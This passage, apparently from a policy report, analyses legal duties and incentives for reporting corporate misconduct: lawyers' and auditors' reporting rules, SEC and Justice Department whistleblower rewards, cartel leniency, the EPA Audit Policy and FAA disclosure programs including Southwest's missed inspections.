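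Rule 1.13 and Part 205 also protect different people. Under Rule 1.13, a lawyer whose board refuses to deal with a clear violation may disclose it to outsiders, but only to prevent substantial injury to the organization. Part 205 also allows disclosure to protect investors. The difference could matter when a company sells new shares at a fraudulently inflated price, because the company gains from the fraud, at least until someone discovers it. Rule 1.13's permission also does not extend to lawyers hired to investigate the suspected violation or defend the company against it.

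### The auditor's one-day deadline

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives investors an opinion on them. According to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), Section 10A of the Act requires an auditor who learns of a possible illegal act to first tell the appropriate managers as soon as possible and make sure that the audit committee or board knows.

Most cases should end there. The auditor must make a formal report to the board only after concluding that the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, that senior management has not taken timely and proper action, and that this failure will probably lead the auditor to resign or depart from the standard audit opinion.

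If the board receives the formal report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy by then, it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. The SEC warned when it wrote its rules that an auditor can't avoid this duty by resigning, according to the Journal of Accountancy (1997).

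Congress thus imposed much the same duty on auditors that the SEC later declined to impose on lawyers. One reason for the difference is that investors rely on the auditor's opinion, while a lawyer advises the company in confidence. Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover a company's communications with its auditor.

Once a board receives an auditor's formal report under Section 10A, the company has a legal duty to tell the SEC. The Justice Department does not treat a disclosure as voluntary if the company already had to make it, so a company that hopes for a declination has a strong reason to go to prosecutors before the report arrives, while the auditor is still asking questions.

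### How often lawyers and auditors have used these rules

Auditors and boards rarely send the SEC a section 10A report. GAO counted 29 from 1996, when the requirement took effect, to May 15, 2003, or about four a year. In one year around the end of that period, the SEC's enforcement division handled about 600 cases, and about 23% of them (nearly 140) involved accounting or auditing.

The SEC's staff said they investigated every report. Of the 29 companies, 8 had faced SEC action and 10 were still under investigation. The SEC had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem or gone out of business. The reports that were made therefore seem to have been useful.

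The accounting profession explained the low number by saying that managers and directors usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it. In GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*, an earlier study, SEC officials accepted this as one reason but also pointed to auditors who decided that no report was necessary. Both explanations fit the figures, because formal reports will be rare if the threat of one works well or if auditors are reluctant to make them.

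By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report under section 10A. In five, the auditors agreed to suspensions of one to ten years from SEC work. In a sixth they paid penalties, and the seventh was still in court.

*The SEC's Enforcement Record against Auditors* (Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal, 2018) covers charges of every kind against auditors. It examines 533 companies that the SEC accused of misreporting their accounts between 1996 and 2009. The SEC also charged the auditor in 93 of these cases, or 17%. In 69% of those 93 cases, it named only an individual partner, not the firm. The study found no evidence that audit firms lost significant numbers of clients after SEC charges.

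They caution that 17% may not be too low, because a competent auditor can miss a well-hidden fraud. But for an auditor deciding whether to confront a client, the figure means that the SEC usually doesn't charge the auditor even when it catches the client.

Lawyers have faced even less enforcement. The SEC can censure lawyers who break Part 205, or suspend or bar them from practicing before it, but as of June 2022 it had never brought a case under the duty to report up, according to Halper and colleagues. Because these reports stay inside the company, outsiders can't tell how often lawyers comply.

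Breaches are also hard to prove. The SEC originally wanted lawyers to keep records of their reports and the responses, but dropped the idea after almost unanimous opposition. Commenters warned that managers would be less honest with a lawyer who took notes, and that the notes would help people suing the company. Privilege may protect any records that exist.

### Does a duty to report reward not knowing?

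The lawyer in the example has a duty only because she saw the email. If she had written the annual report from management's summary, she would have had nothing to report. Part 205 forbids her to ignore the obvious meaning of evidence in front of her, but her duty begins only when she "becomes aware" of that evidence. A lawyer who fears losing a client may therefore prefer not to ask for the sales files. The duty is even easier to avoid under Model Rule 1.13, which requires knowledge, because even a strong suspicion may not be enough.

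A common argument is that the law can require people to investigate as well as to report. In March 2022 Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, suggested requiring lawyers to investigate red flags and check the facts behind their legal opinions. Halper and colleagues object that the SEC could not enforce such a duty without intruding on privileged advice, and that executives might consult lawyers less. Less consultation would be a loss, because a lawyer who hears about a plan early may be able to talk the client out of it.

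It is easier to require auditors to look for illegal acts, since checking is already their job. Under section 10A, an audit must include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that directly and materially affect the figures in the accounts. An auditor who skips those procedures breaks the rules even if no evidence of a crime turns up.

### The plan to make auditors look harder

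An ordinary audit includes no procedures designed to detect illegal acts that affect the accounts indirectly, which leaves a large gap in auditors' duty to look for wrongdoing. These acts include breaches of environmental or money-laundering law, which affect the accounts mainly through later fines. Auditing standards distinguish them from acts with a direct effect, such as tax violations. The law firm Sidley (2023) notes that the current standard presumes auditors lack a sufficient basis for recognizing violations with an indirect effect.

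If a chemical company illegally dumps waste, its auditor must follow up any signs of the dumping that it notices. The auditor normally does not have to look for such signs, even though the eventual fine could be large enough to matter to investors.

In June 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, proposed abolishing the distinction. The proposal would have required auditors to identify every law whose breach could reasonably have a material effect on the accounts, assess the risk of a breach, look for signs of one, and tell management and the audit committee what they found (PCAOB, 2023).

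The board approved the proposal for public comment by three votes to two, and neither of its certified public accountants supported it, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper. In a statement published by the PCAOB, one dissenter argued that the plan would be very costly and would require legal expertise "well beyond the auditor's core competency". Dunshee (2024), in *PCAOB's "NOCLAR" Proposal*, counted nearly 200 comment letters.

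The PCAOB set the plan aside in November 2024, as Ho (2024) reported in *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*. In May 2026 the board's new leaders dropped nearly all the projects they had inherited, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). But in June 2026 they asked the public whether to resume this one, Ho (2026) reported in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*.

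The project is back on the agenda. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* describes a "scalable, risk-based approach" and says staff are still drawing up a plan and will consider how to align the standard with section 10A. A new version will probably be narrower. Steven Laughton, who joined the board in 2026, used the 2023 proposal to illustrate why he prefers smaller steps, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting*.

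A narrower duty to pursue specific warnings, such as a regulator's letter or a run of complaints to the company's hotline, could still reduce the incentive to stay ignorant. The dissenter's objection is much weaker against this duty than against having auditors survey every law that might matter, which is closer to a lawyer's work. An auditor doesn't need to be an expert in environmental law to ask what the company did about a letter accusing it of dumping waste.

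## Whistleblower rewards and the race to report first

A company lawyer or auditor who finds signs of fraud must tell the company's managers or directors. An ordinary employee usually has no such duty but may earn millions of dollars by telling the government. A company that finds a crime may therefore be competing with its own staff to report first, because a report generally counts as voluntary only if the government doesn't already know about the crime.

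### What the SEC pays

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to pay people whose tips lead to successful cases. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the terms. A case must bring more than $1 million in sanctions, which can include penalties and disgorgement. The SEC then pays the whistleblowers in that case a total of 10% to 30% of the money it collects. If it collects nothing, it pays no award. This happened in 2025 to one person whose information had saved investigators a lot of time.

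Only individuals can claim an award. They must come forward before the authorities question them about the matter, and must offer information from their own knowledge or analysis. People who took part in the misconduct can still collect, but usually get less. In fiscal 2025 the SEC cut four awards because the whistleblower had participated in or profited from the misconduct, and eight because the whistleblower had waited too long to report.

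The SEC presumes that it will pay the full 30% if that comes to no more than about $5 million and the whistleblower did nothing that counts against them. Someone whose tip brings in $10 million can thus expect $3 million, while a tip that brings in $40 million could earn anything from $4 million to $12 million.

The totals vary widely from year to year. The figures below come from Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), the SEC's report, and Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

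| Fiscal year | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few large awards can change these totals a lot, and figures for short periods are even less reliable. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, but over the full year it made more awards than in either of the previous two. Smoak still thinks the agency has become stingier.

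The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. Most tips never earn an award. Of the people who applied for an award and got a final decision that year, about one in seven succeeded (48 awards and 275 denials). Future awards may also shrink, since they are a share of what the SEC collects. According to WilmerHale, the SEC obtained about $1.1 billion from 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, a continued decline.

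### Compliance staff, auditors and confidentiality agreements

Companies pay compliance officers, internal auditors and outside investigators to look for wrongdoing. If these people could collect rewards for reporting what they found to the government, companies would have another reason not to look. The SEC therefore generally does not reward them for information they learned through that work. It also excludes directors and officers who heard of the misconduct from someone else or through the company's reporting system, and outside accountants who learned of a client's violation during a required audit.

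An otherwise excluded compliance officer can still qualify for a reward if the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or if the company is about to obstruct an investigation. The officer can also qualify 120 days after reporting the matter to a supervisor, the audit committee or the company's chief legal or compliance officer.

The SEC also forbids any action that impedes a person from contacting its staff about a possible violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It brought its first case under this rule in 2015 against KBR, the military contractor whose internal investigation had led to the 2014 ruling on privilege. KBR had asked witnesses in some internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview without the legal department's approval.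 The SEC knew of no one the statement had stopped from contacting its staff, but KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording. A company can still claim privilege over its lawyers' conversations with employees, but it can't stop those employees from telling the SEC what happened.

### The Justice Department's own rewards

The SEC can pay only for tips about securities law, so it cannot reward someone who reports that a privately held company is paying bribes. The Justice Department started a three-year pilot program on August 1, 2024, partly to fill this gap. The program, set out in *Department of Justice Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024), originally covered four subjects: crimes involving financial institutions, foreign corruption, bribery of US officials, and health-care fraud mainly against private insurers and patients.

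Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)* (2025) dates the revised guidance to May 12, 2025, the day the Criminal Division also revised its self-disclosure policy. According to the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*, the program now also covers fraud against the United States; trade and customs fraud; immigration offenses by companies; and corporate violations involving sanctions, support for terrorism, or cartels.

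Unlike the SEC, the department doesn't have to pay anyone. Its decisions are discretionary, and whistleblowers can't appeal them. Awards come out of forfeited assets, so a whistleblower gets nothing if a case ends in a large criminal fine but no forfeiture. The department also compensates individual victims in full before it pays an award. Under the 2024 terms, all the whistleblowers in one case could share at most $50 million: 30% of the first $100 million forfeited plus 5% of the next $400 million.

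On October 20, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a second program, run by its National Fraud Enforcement Division, that rewards tips about health-care fraud and fraud against certain government programs. It pays much less but much sooner.

| | SEC | Justice Department, 2024 pilot | Fraud Division, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | More than $1 million in sanctions | More than $1 million in net forfeiture | Criminal charges |
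| Amount | 10–30% of money collected | Up to 30% of the first $100 million; up to 5% of the next $400 million | $10,000–$30,000 |
| People who took part | Usually a smaller award | No award, unless their role was minimal | No award if they actively participated |

The newer program could work in cases where the others can't, such as when a small clinic has already spent the money it stole. The clinic may have nothing left to forfeit, but prosecutors can still charge its owner. A whistleblower who collects the early payment also remains eligible for a larger award from another program. But $30,000 is poor compensation for someone who loses a career over a tip.

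The Justice Department's 2024 pilot has been slow to give whistleblowers the certainty that makes a reward persuasive. On October 6, 2026, more than two years after the pilot began, the department still listed the forms for claiming an award as "available soon".

### The two 120-day periods

The SEC and the Justice Department both want employees to be able to warn their company without losing a reward to a colleague who goes straight to the government. If an employee reports internally and then tells the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as though it had arrived on the day of the internal report. The Justice Department's program has the same rule. If the company investigates and passes on what it finds, the employee can earn a reward for that information too, provided the employee also files a tip in time.

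The second 120-day period applies to the company and is an exception to the rule that prosecutors must not already know of the crime. AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that, under the March 2026 version, a company can still qualify after a whistleblower has reported both internally and to the department. The company must report "as soon as reasonably practicable", and no later than 120 days after it received the internal report, and must meet all the policy's other conditions. Earlier guidance offered a presumption of a declination to a company that reported within 120 days. The new wording drops that presumption and makes clear that a company can report too late even within the 120 days.

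Suppose an employee of a listed company discovers that a sales team is bribing foreign officials.

| Day | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The employee tells the compliance department | Both 120-day periods begin |
| 20 | A colleague tells the SEC about the bribes | The employee can still claim to have been first |
| 40 | The employee tells the SEC and the Justice Department | Both agencies treat the tip as if it had arrived on day 0 |
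| 70 | The company reports to both agencies | It can still qualify for a declination |
| 120 | Both periods end | A later tip counts only from the day the employee sends it, and a later company report falls outside the exception |

The company can't safely wait until day 119, because prosecutors may decide that it could have reported on day 50. The Justice Department also requires the company to report before the department contacts it, so a call from a prosecutor on day 60 could end the period early.

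The company usually doesn't know whether the employee has gone to the government, since an employee with a lawyer can submit a tip anonymously. If nobody has submitted one, the ordinary test of reasonable promptness applies, and prosecutors have often accepted delays of about six months. But a company that relies on those six months loses its protection if the employee told prosecutors in the second week. The sensible course is to assume from day 0 that a tip exists.

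In the example, the company could receive a declination from prosecutors and still get no self-reporting credit from the SEC, because the colleague told the SEC's staff on day 20.

The Justice Department's exception also doesn't cover a company whose employee goes to prosecutors without complaining internally. Companies therefore have a reason to run a hotline that employees trust, since an internal complaint can preserve the chance of a declination even after the government has heard about the crime.

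### Why *Digital Realty* sends employees to the SEC

The 120-day rules preserve an employee's priority for a reward, but they don't protect the employee's job. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that his supervisor had removed internal controls and hidden millions of dollars in cost overruns on a development in Hong Kong. Somers, who had not told the SEC, alleged that the company fired him for raising these concerns.

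Somers sued under Dodd-Frank, which forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers, but in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not protect him. Ginsburg (2018), writing for the Court, cited the act's definition of a whistleblower as a person who gives information "to the Commission". An SEC rule had extended the protection to employees who reported only internally, but the Court held that the agency could not override the definition.

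Employees like Somers still have some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers reports to a supervisor, but it is weaker than Dodd-Frank's. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee must first complain to the Labor Department, within 180 days, and can recover back pay. Dodd-Frank lets an employee go directly to federal court, usually within six years, and recover double back pay. For someone who earned $200,000 a year and spent two years out of work, the difference would be $400,000, before interest and legal costs.

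An employee who reports to both the company and the SEC can get Dodd-Frank's stronger protection against retaliation. According to the National Law Review, that protection covers the internal report only if the employee contacted the SEC before the employer retaliated and both reports concerned the same matter. An employee who reports internally on day 0 and is fired on day 10 can still file an SEC tip on day 11 and keep day 0 as the reporting date for a reward, but the tip comes too late for Dodd-Frank to protect against that dismissal.

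A cautious employee would therefore tell the SEC before the company, or tell both on the same day. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, advises employees to be wary of internal channels because they exist to benefit the company and may not protect those who use them. *Digital Realty* strengthens that advice for employees of listed companies. The decision also undercuts the SEC's effort to encourage internal reporting, because employees are now safest using the company's hotline if the SEC already has the same information.

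The ruling also affects the lawyers and auditors who must report internally before they go outside the company. The government had warned the Court about this. The justices replied that such people gain the protection as soon as they also tell the SEC, but that does little to help someone the company fires before then.

### Do rewards bypass the hotline or hurry the company?

Critics of rewards predict that employees will skip internal channels, so companies will lose the chance to stop misconduct early and to report it first. Supporters predict that companies will report sooner because they know their employees have a reason to talk. Both could be right, since a company that loses some complaints to the SEC may still hurry to report the ones it receives.

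The best-known figure against the first prediction comes from SEC records of award winners. Bloomberg Law's *Government Whistleblower and Compliance Programs Share Same Goals* reports that nearly 83% of those who had worked for the company raised their concerns internally before going to the SEC. The article also cites nine years of data on retaliation cases, in which over 90% of the employees had reported internally first. It concludes that employees usually go to the government because the company's system failed them.

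The 83% figure shows that most whistleblowers who won awards had reported internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about the problem. But award winners are a small group compared with everyone who sends a tip, and the SEC may pay a higher percentage to someone who reported internally. The figure also doesn't show what these people would have done without a reward. The share in retaliation cases is even less informative, because an employer can hardly punish an employee for a report it doesn't know about.

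Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, come closer to testing how rewards affect whistleblowing. They studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that defrauded the government and keep part of the recovery. Appeals-court rulings had changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain, so the researchers could compare employees' behavior under stronger and weaker incentives. Stronger incentives brought more lawsuits. The Justice Department also spent longer investigating them and joined a larger share, and a larger share ended in a settlement. These results suggest that the money did not mainly attract people with weak claims.

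The study supports the basic case for rewards, that they bring useful information to the government. But an increase in lawsuits doesn't mean that employees stopped using internal hotlines, because many may have complained there first. The False Claims Act also differs from the SEC's program in that whistleblowers file their own lawsuits and can sometimes continue them without the government.

If rewards drew complaints away from companies, the loss could be serious. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) examined more than a million internal reports from a company that runs hotlines for other businesses. Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. This correlation may arise because well-run companies both encourage complaints and commit fewer offenses. It is still good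 evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a corrupt company, and it is consistent with the view that managers can fix problems they hear about early.

Neither study measures whether rewards make companies report sooner. The main argument that they do is that rewards raise a company's chance of getting caught. In the earlier example, where ten people know of a bribery scheme, reporting becomes cheaper for the company than staying silent once a reward raises each person's chance of exposing the scheme from 3% to about 5.4%.

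That calculation assumes that a reward tempts all ten. If eight of them took part in the bribery, the Justice Department's program offers most of them nothing, and the other two would each need about a 14% chance of talking to have the same effect. Rewards should therefore hurry companies more where many innocent people can see the wrongdoing, such as false billing that passes through a large accounts department, than where a few guilty executives keep the secret. The SEC is willing to pay people who took part, which gives its program more reach in those secretive cases but means paying some wrongdoers.

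Leniency for the company can also affect an employee's whistleblower award. Suppose the SEC would ordinarily collect $10 million in disgorgement and a $10 million penalty, so a whistleblower could receive between $2 million and $6 million. If the employee complains internally first, and the company reports promptly enough to avoid the penalty, the SEC collects only $10 million and can pay at most $3 million. The presumption of a full 30% makes that $3 million fairly likely, so an employee who expected a small percentage of the larger sum may receive more. But an employee with strong evidence, who could hope for close to $6 million, has a financial reason to prefer that the company not report first.

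The agencies offset this only in part by raising the award percentage for people who report internally, because awards are capped at 30 percent. A 2024 JD Supra article doubted whether the Justice Department's incentives to report internally would be enough. They may well be enough for an employee who trusts the company and mainly wants the misconduct to stop, but they are less likely to persuade one who expects retaliation, particularly since *Digital Realty*.

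## Leniency for cartels, polluters and airlines

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. Like a company that pays bribes, a cartel member has to worry that its own staff will talk, but it also has to worry that the other members will. US antitrust prosecutors have exploited that worry since 1993 by sparing only the first member to confess. Regulators of pollution and aviation offer different terms because they usually deal with companies that acted alone.

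### Only the first cartel member escapes

The antitrust chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, *7-3.000*, sets out two routes to leniency. Under Type A, a company faces no criminal charges if it confesses before the Antitrust Division has opened an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. It must also report promptly after discovering the crime, cooperate throughout, improve its compliance program and do its best to repay the people it harmed. A company that forced others to join, or clearly led or started the cartel, can't qualify.

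Type B is for a company that comes forward later. It can still escape charges if no other cartel member has qualified and the division doesn't yet have enough evidence to convict it. The other members can't get a declination, however well they cooperate.

A company that suspects it belongs to a cartel can ask for a "marker", which holds its place in line. It has to identify itself, the industry and the kind of conduct it has found, but it can finish investigating afterwards. Nobody else can get a marker for the same cartel in the meantime.

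Type A leniency also protects the company's current directors, officers and employees if they cooperate, which an ordinary corporate settlement does not. An executive who fixed prices therefore has a personal reason to want the company to confess. If the company won't, the executive can apply alone, provided the division hasn't yet heard of the cartel. The division considers prison sentences for individuals the best deterrent to cartels, but it forgoes them for cooperating staff at one company to get evidence against people at the others.

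### Why the rule starts a race

Suppose two companies have fixed prices. A convicted company pays a $100 million fine and repays customers $30 million. The first to confess pays only the $30 million. If neither confesses, prosecutors have a 20% chance of discovering the cartel, so each company expects to pay $26 million. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to pay $80 million.

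| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: $26 million; B: $26 million | A: $130 million; B: $30 million |
| A confesses | A: $30 million; B: $130 million | A: $80 million; B: $80 million |

A company that had committed the crime alone would keep quiet, because silence would cost it $26 million and confessing $30 million. A would also keep quiet if it were certain that B would. But if A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will confess, silence costs A $36.4 million on average and confessing costs $35 million. Confessing becomes cheaper once A puts that chance above about 7%. B can do the same calculation, and its doubts about A give A another reason to expect B to confess.

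The race depends on having a single winner. If the second company to confess got the same treatment as the first, A could wait until it heard that B had confessed and then confess too, at a cost of $30 million. Waiting would never cost A more than going first, so neither company would have a reason to hurry.

Even when only one company can receive leniency, two companies that fully trust each other will stay silent. The rule is therefore least likely to break up cartels whose members trust each other most.

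### Has leniency reduced the number of cartels?

Leniency is meant to reduce the number of cartels, but nobody can count the ones that remain secret, so a large number of confessions doesn't prove that the policy works. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, addressed this problem by modeling how the number of discoveries should change over time. If leniency makes existing cartels easier to catch, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also discourages companies from forming new cartels, discoveries should later drop below their original level, because there are fewer cartels to find.

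Miller tested the model on all the cartel charges that US prosecutors filed over 20 years. Discoveries peaked after the 1993 policy began and then fell, which is consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence. This evidence is good but indirect, because discoveries could also have fallen if cartels learned to hide better, or if prosecutors busy with confessions spent less time looking for other cases. The evidence from Europe is weaker. Data from 1990 to 2003 don't show that the European Commission's 1996 leniency program made collusion harder, though they end soon after the Commission revised the program in 2002.

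Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, used a laboratory pricing game to observe how cartels form under different rules. Each subject played a company selling a product similar to its rivals' and set prices repeatedly without knowing when the game would end, according to *Fines, Leniency, Rewards and Organized Crime*. The researchers varied the fine and the chance of getting caught.

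With fines but no leniency, subjects formed fewer cartels, but those they formed charged higher prices. Subjects used the fines to punish each other, although this was costly. Adding leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable, apparently because subjects expected prices to fall after a confession. Prices fell to the competitive level only when the researchers paid subjects to report.

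No subject risked prison or the loss of a career, so the size of these effects may not carry over to real executives. The result on surviving cartels is still a useful warning that leniency could reduce the number of cartels without making customers of the remaining ones any better off.

Companies seem to have become less eager to confess. Fines and confessions had both been falling for several years before the Justice Department revised its leniency policy in April 2022, according to JD Supra. There may have been fewer cartels, or members may have been less afraid of getting caught. The revision added a requirement to report promptly. Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Antitrust Division, warned in the department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy* that companies "sitting on their hands" would lose their chance of leniency.

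A newer program pays antitrust whistleblowers, so companies seeking leniency now compete with them, as well as with other cartel members, to report first. Pillsbury's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* points out that a tip from an employee can deprive the company of leniency. Type A is no longer available once the division has heard about the cartel from someone else. The program should therefore make companies quicker to confess, even when cartel members trust each other completely.

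### The EPA's Audit Policy

Unlike a cartel member, a company that pollutes illegally usually has no partner who could confess first. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered such companies leniency under its Audit Policy since 1995. An environmental penalty recovers what the company gained, for example by delaying the purchase of a filter, and adds a punishment called the "gravity" component. The EPA can waive the whole gravity component if the company meets the policy's conditions, according to Today's General Counsel's *Leveraging the EPA's Audit Policy for Compliance and Risk Reduction*. The agency also gives a "loose assurance" that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution (Toffel and Short, 2008, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*).

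The main conditions are stricter and more precise than the Justice Department's:

- The company found the violation through its own audit or compliance system, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovering the violation, and before a regulator would probably have found it.
- It corrected the problem, in most cases within 60 days, and took steps to stop it from happening again.
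- The violation didn't cause serious harm or create an imminent danger, and the company hadn't committed a similar one in the past several years.

The EPA counted roughly 28,000 facilities that disclosed violations under the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. But many of the violations are minor. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports that companies made about 545 disclosures a year through the agency's online system, and that more than half concerned emergency-planning rules.

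The policy's terms help explain this. A company that forgot to file a report on the chemicals it stores can correct the mistake almost for free, so waiving the punishment removes nearly the whole cost of confessing. A company that never installed a $3 million filter has to buy one within weeks and hand over what it saved by waiting, and the waived punishment may offset only a small part of that expense. The policy also excludes the violations that did the most harm.

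### What prompts polluters to confess

Researchers disagree about whether inspections make companies more likely to disclose. Toffel and Short cite earlier studies, including one of their own from the same year, that link disclosure with more inspections and enforcement actions. If these studies are right, regulators have to spend heavily on enforcement to get voluntary reports.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. It finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase use of the policy, and concludes that the EPA can do relatively little to encourage disclosure. It also finds that large companies use the policy more than small ones.

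The choice of comparison group weakens that conclusion. Regulators often catch violations by inspecting, so companies that got caught were probably inspected more than most. If disclosing companies were also inspected more than most, the two groups could look alike even if inspections prompted the disclosures. A better comparison would include companies whose violations nobody had found, but researchers can't identify them.

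The disagreement matters now because the EPA is relying more on disclosure and less on enforcement. Kelley Drye's *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* describes an agency that favors voluntary reports and help with compliance over an adversarial approach. Aldhous (2026), in *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows*, describes a broader retreat from protecting clean air and water. If inspections do prompt disclosure, weaker enforcement will give companies less reason to use the Audit Policy just as the agency comes to depend on it.

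### Do companies that confess pollute less?

Toffel and Short also studied what happened after companies disclosed. They took 688 facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act and had disclosed violations, and matched each with facilities in the same industry that had not disclosed but had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. They then compared the two groups' accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a burst tank.

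In the 2008 version of the study, the expected number of accidental releases fell by 20% relative to the matched group after a facility disclosed. That was about 0.35 fewer releases a year, against a sample average of 1.7. Inspections of the disclosing facilities fell by 17%.

Nearly all the improvement came from facilities with clean records. Their releases fell by 23%, while facilities with recent violations showed no statistically significant change. Regulators appear to have recognized the difference, since they inspected the clean facilities 23% less often after a disclosure but made no detectable cut in inspections of the others.

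*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. The lighter scrutiny they received therefore seems to have been justified.

Matching makes the groups similar in their recorded characteristics, but it can't show why one company confessed and another didn't. A new plant manager who cares about safety might order an audit, disclose what it finds and also repair the tanks. In that case, better management would explain both the disclosure and the improvement. A regulator can still use disclosure as a sign of better management when deciding where to send inspectors. But a larger reward wouldn't necessarily make other companies pollute less, because it might attract companies that want only the leniency.

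### Pilots' reports and airlines' reports

Aviation has separate programs for individuals and airlines. The program for individuals, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, dates from the mid-1970s. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to report mistakes, near misses and other hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned.

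The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the safety rules, also gives limited immunity to people who report. If a pilot breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

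There is little formal evidence on how much safer this has made flying. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 review by Congress's auditor, which found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for measuring its overall effectiveness.

Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that discloses a violation to the FAA can avoid any penalty, but only if it has a comprehensive plan to fix the underlying problem. The airline's name stays on the report. The FAA is supposed to check the plan, but it didn't do so at Southwest Airlines.

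### Southwest's missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later required airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for fuselage cracks. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) describes how Southwest broke this rule.

By its own account, Southwest discovered on March 14, 2007, that it had missed inspections, and it told its main FAA maintenance inspector the next day. The violation affected 46 aircraft. The inspector should have made sure Southwest grounded them. Instead, he encouraged the airline to use the disclosure program, and the FAA accepted its report on March 19. Southwest said it was now complying with the rule, but it kept flying the aircraft. In the eight days after it first told the FAA, they made 1,451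 flights carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

Another FAA inspector, Bobby Boutris, learned of the problem that month when he saw mechanics in Chicago repairing a crack in a Southwest plane. According to AviationPros' *FAA Blasted on Safety* (2008), he found that the plane was overdue for inspection and later learned that his supervisor already knew. Boutris and a colleague became whistleblowers, and Congress held a hearing on April 3, 2008.

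The Inspector General found several reasons for the failure. A single FAA inspector could accept Southwest's disclosure and close the case without anyone else reviewing it. The Southwest manager who ran the airline's disclosures had worked for that inspector and moved from the FAA to the airline in two weeks. Southwest had also broken four safety directives eight times since December 2006, but the FAA kept accepting its disclosures without making sure its fixes worked.

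The FAA's checks were weak too. Its inspectors hadn't reviewed Southwest's system for following safety directives since 1999. By April 2007, an internal review had found that the inspector knowingly let the flights continue, but the FAA took no enforcement action against the airline until November. It later proposed a $10.2 million fine, according to The Washington Times (2008). The Salt Lake Tribune reported that this was the largest fine the FAA had ever sought from an airline.

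The FAA defended its disclosure programs by saying they uncover safety problems it might otherwise miss, and Southwest's report did reveal one. But the FAA could have been lenient in punishing the airline and still grounded the aircraft. It also trusted an airline with repeated violations, whereas the regulators in Toffel and Short's study reduced inspections only for facilities with clean records.

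The Inspector General recommended that a second official review each disclosure and that inspectors verify the fixes. The FAA agreed to both. It refused to rotate its supervisory inspectors among airlines, a step the Inspector General considered fundamental to better oversight.

### Rivals, offenses and confidentiality

The four programs differ in who else might report, what people report and who learns their names.

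| Program | Who might report first? | Is the conduct an offense? | Who learns the reporter's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel leniency | Other members; employees | Yes, a crime | Prosecutors |
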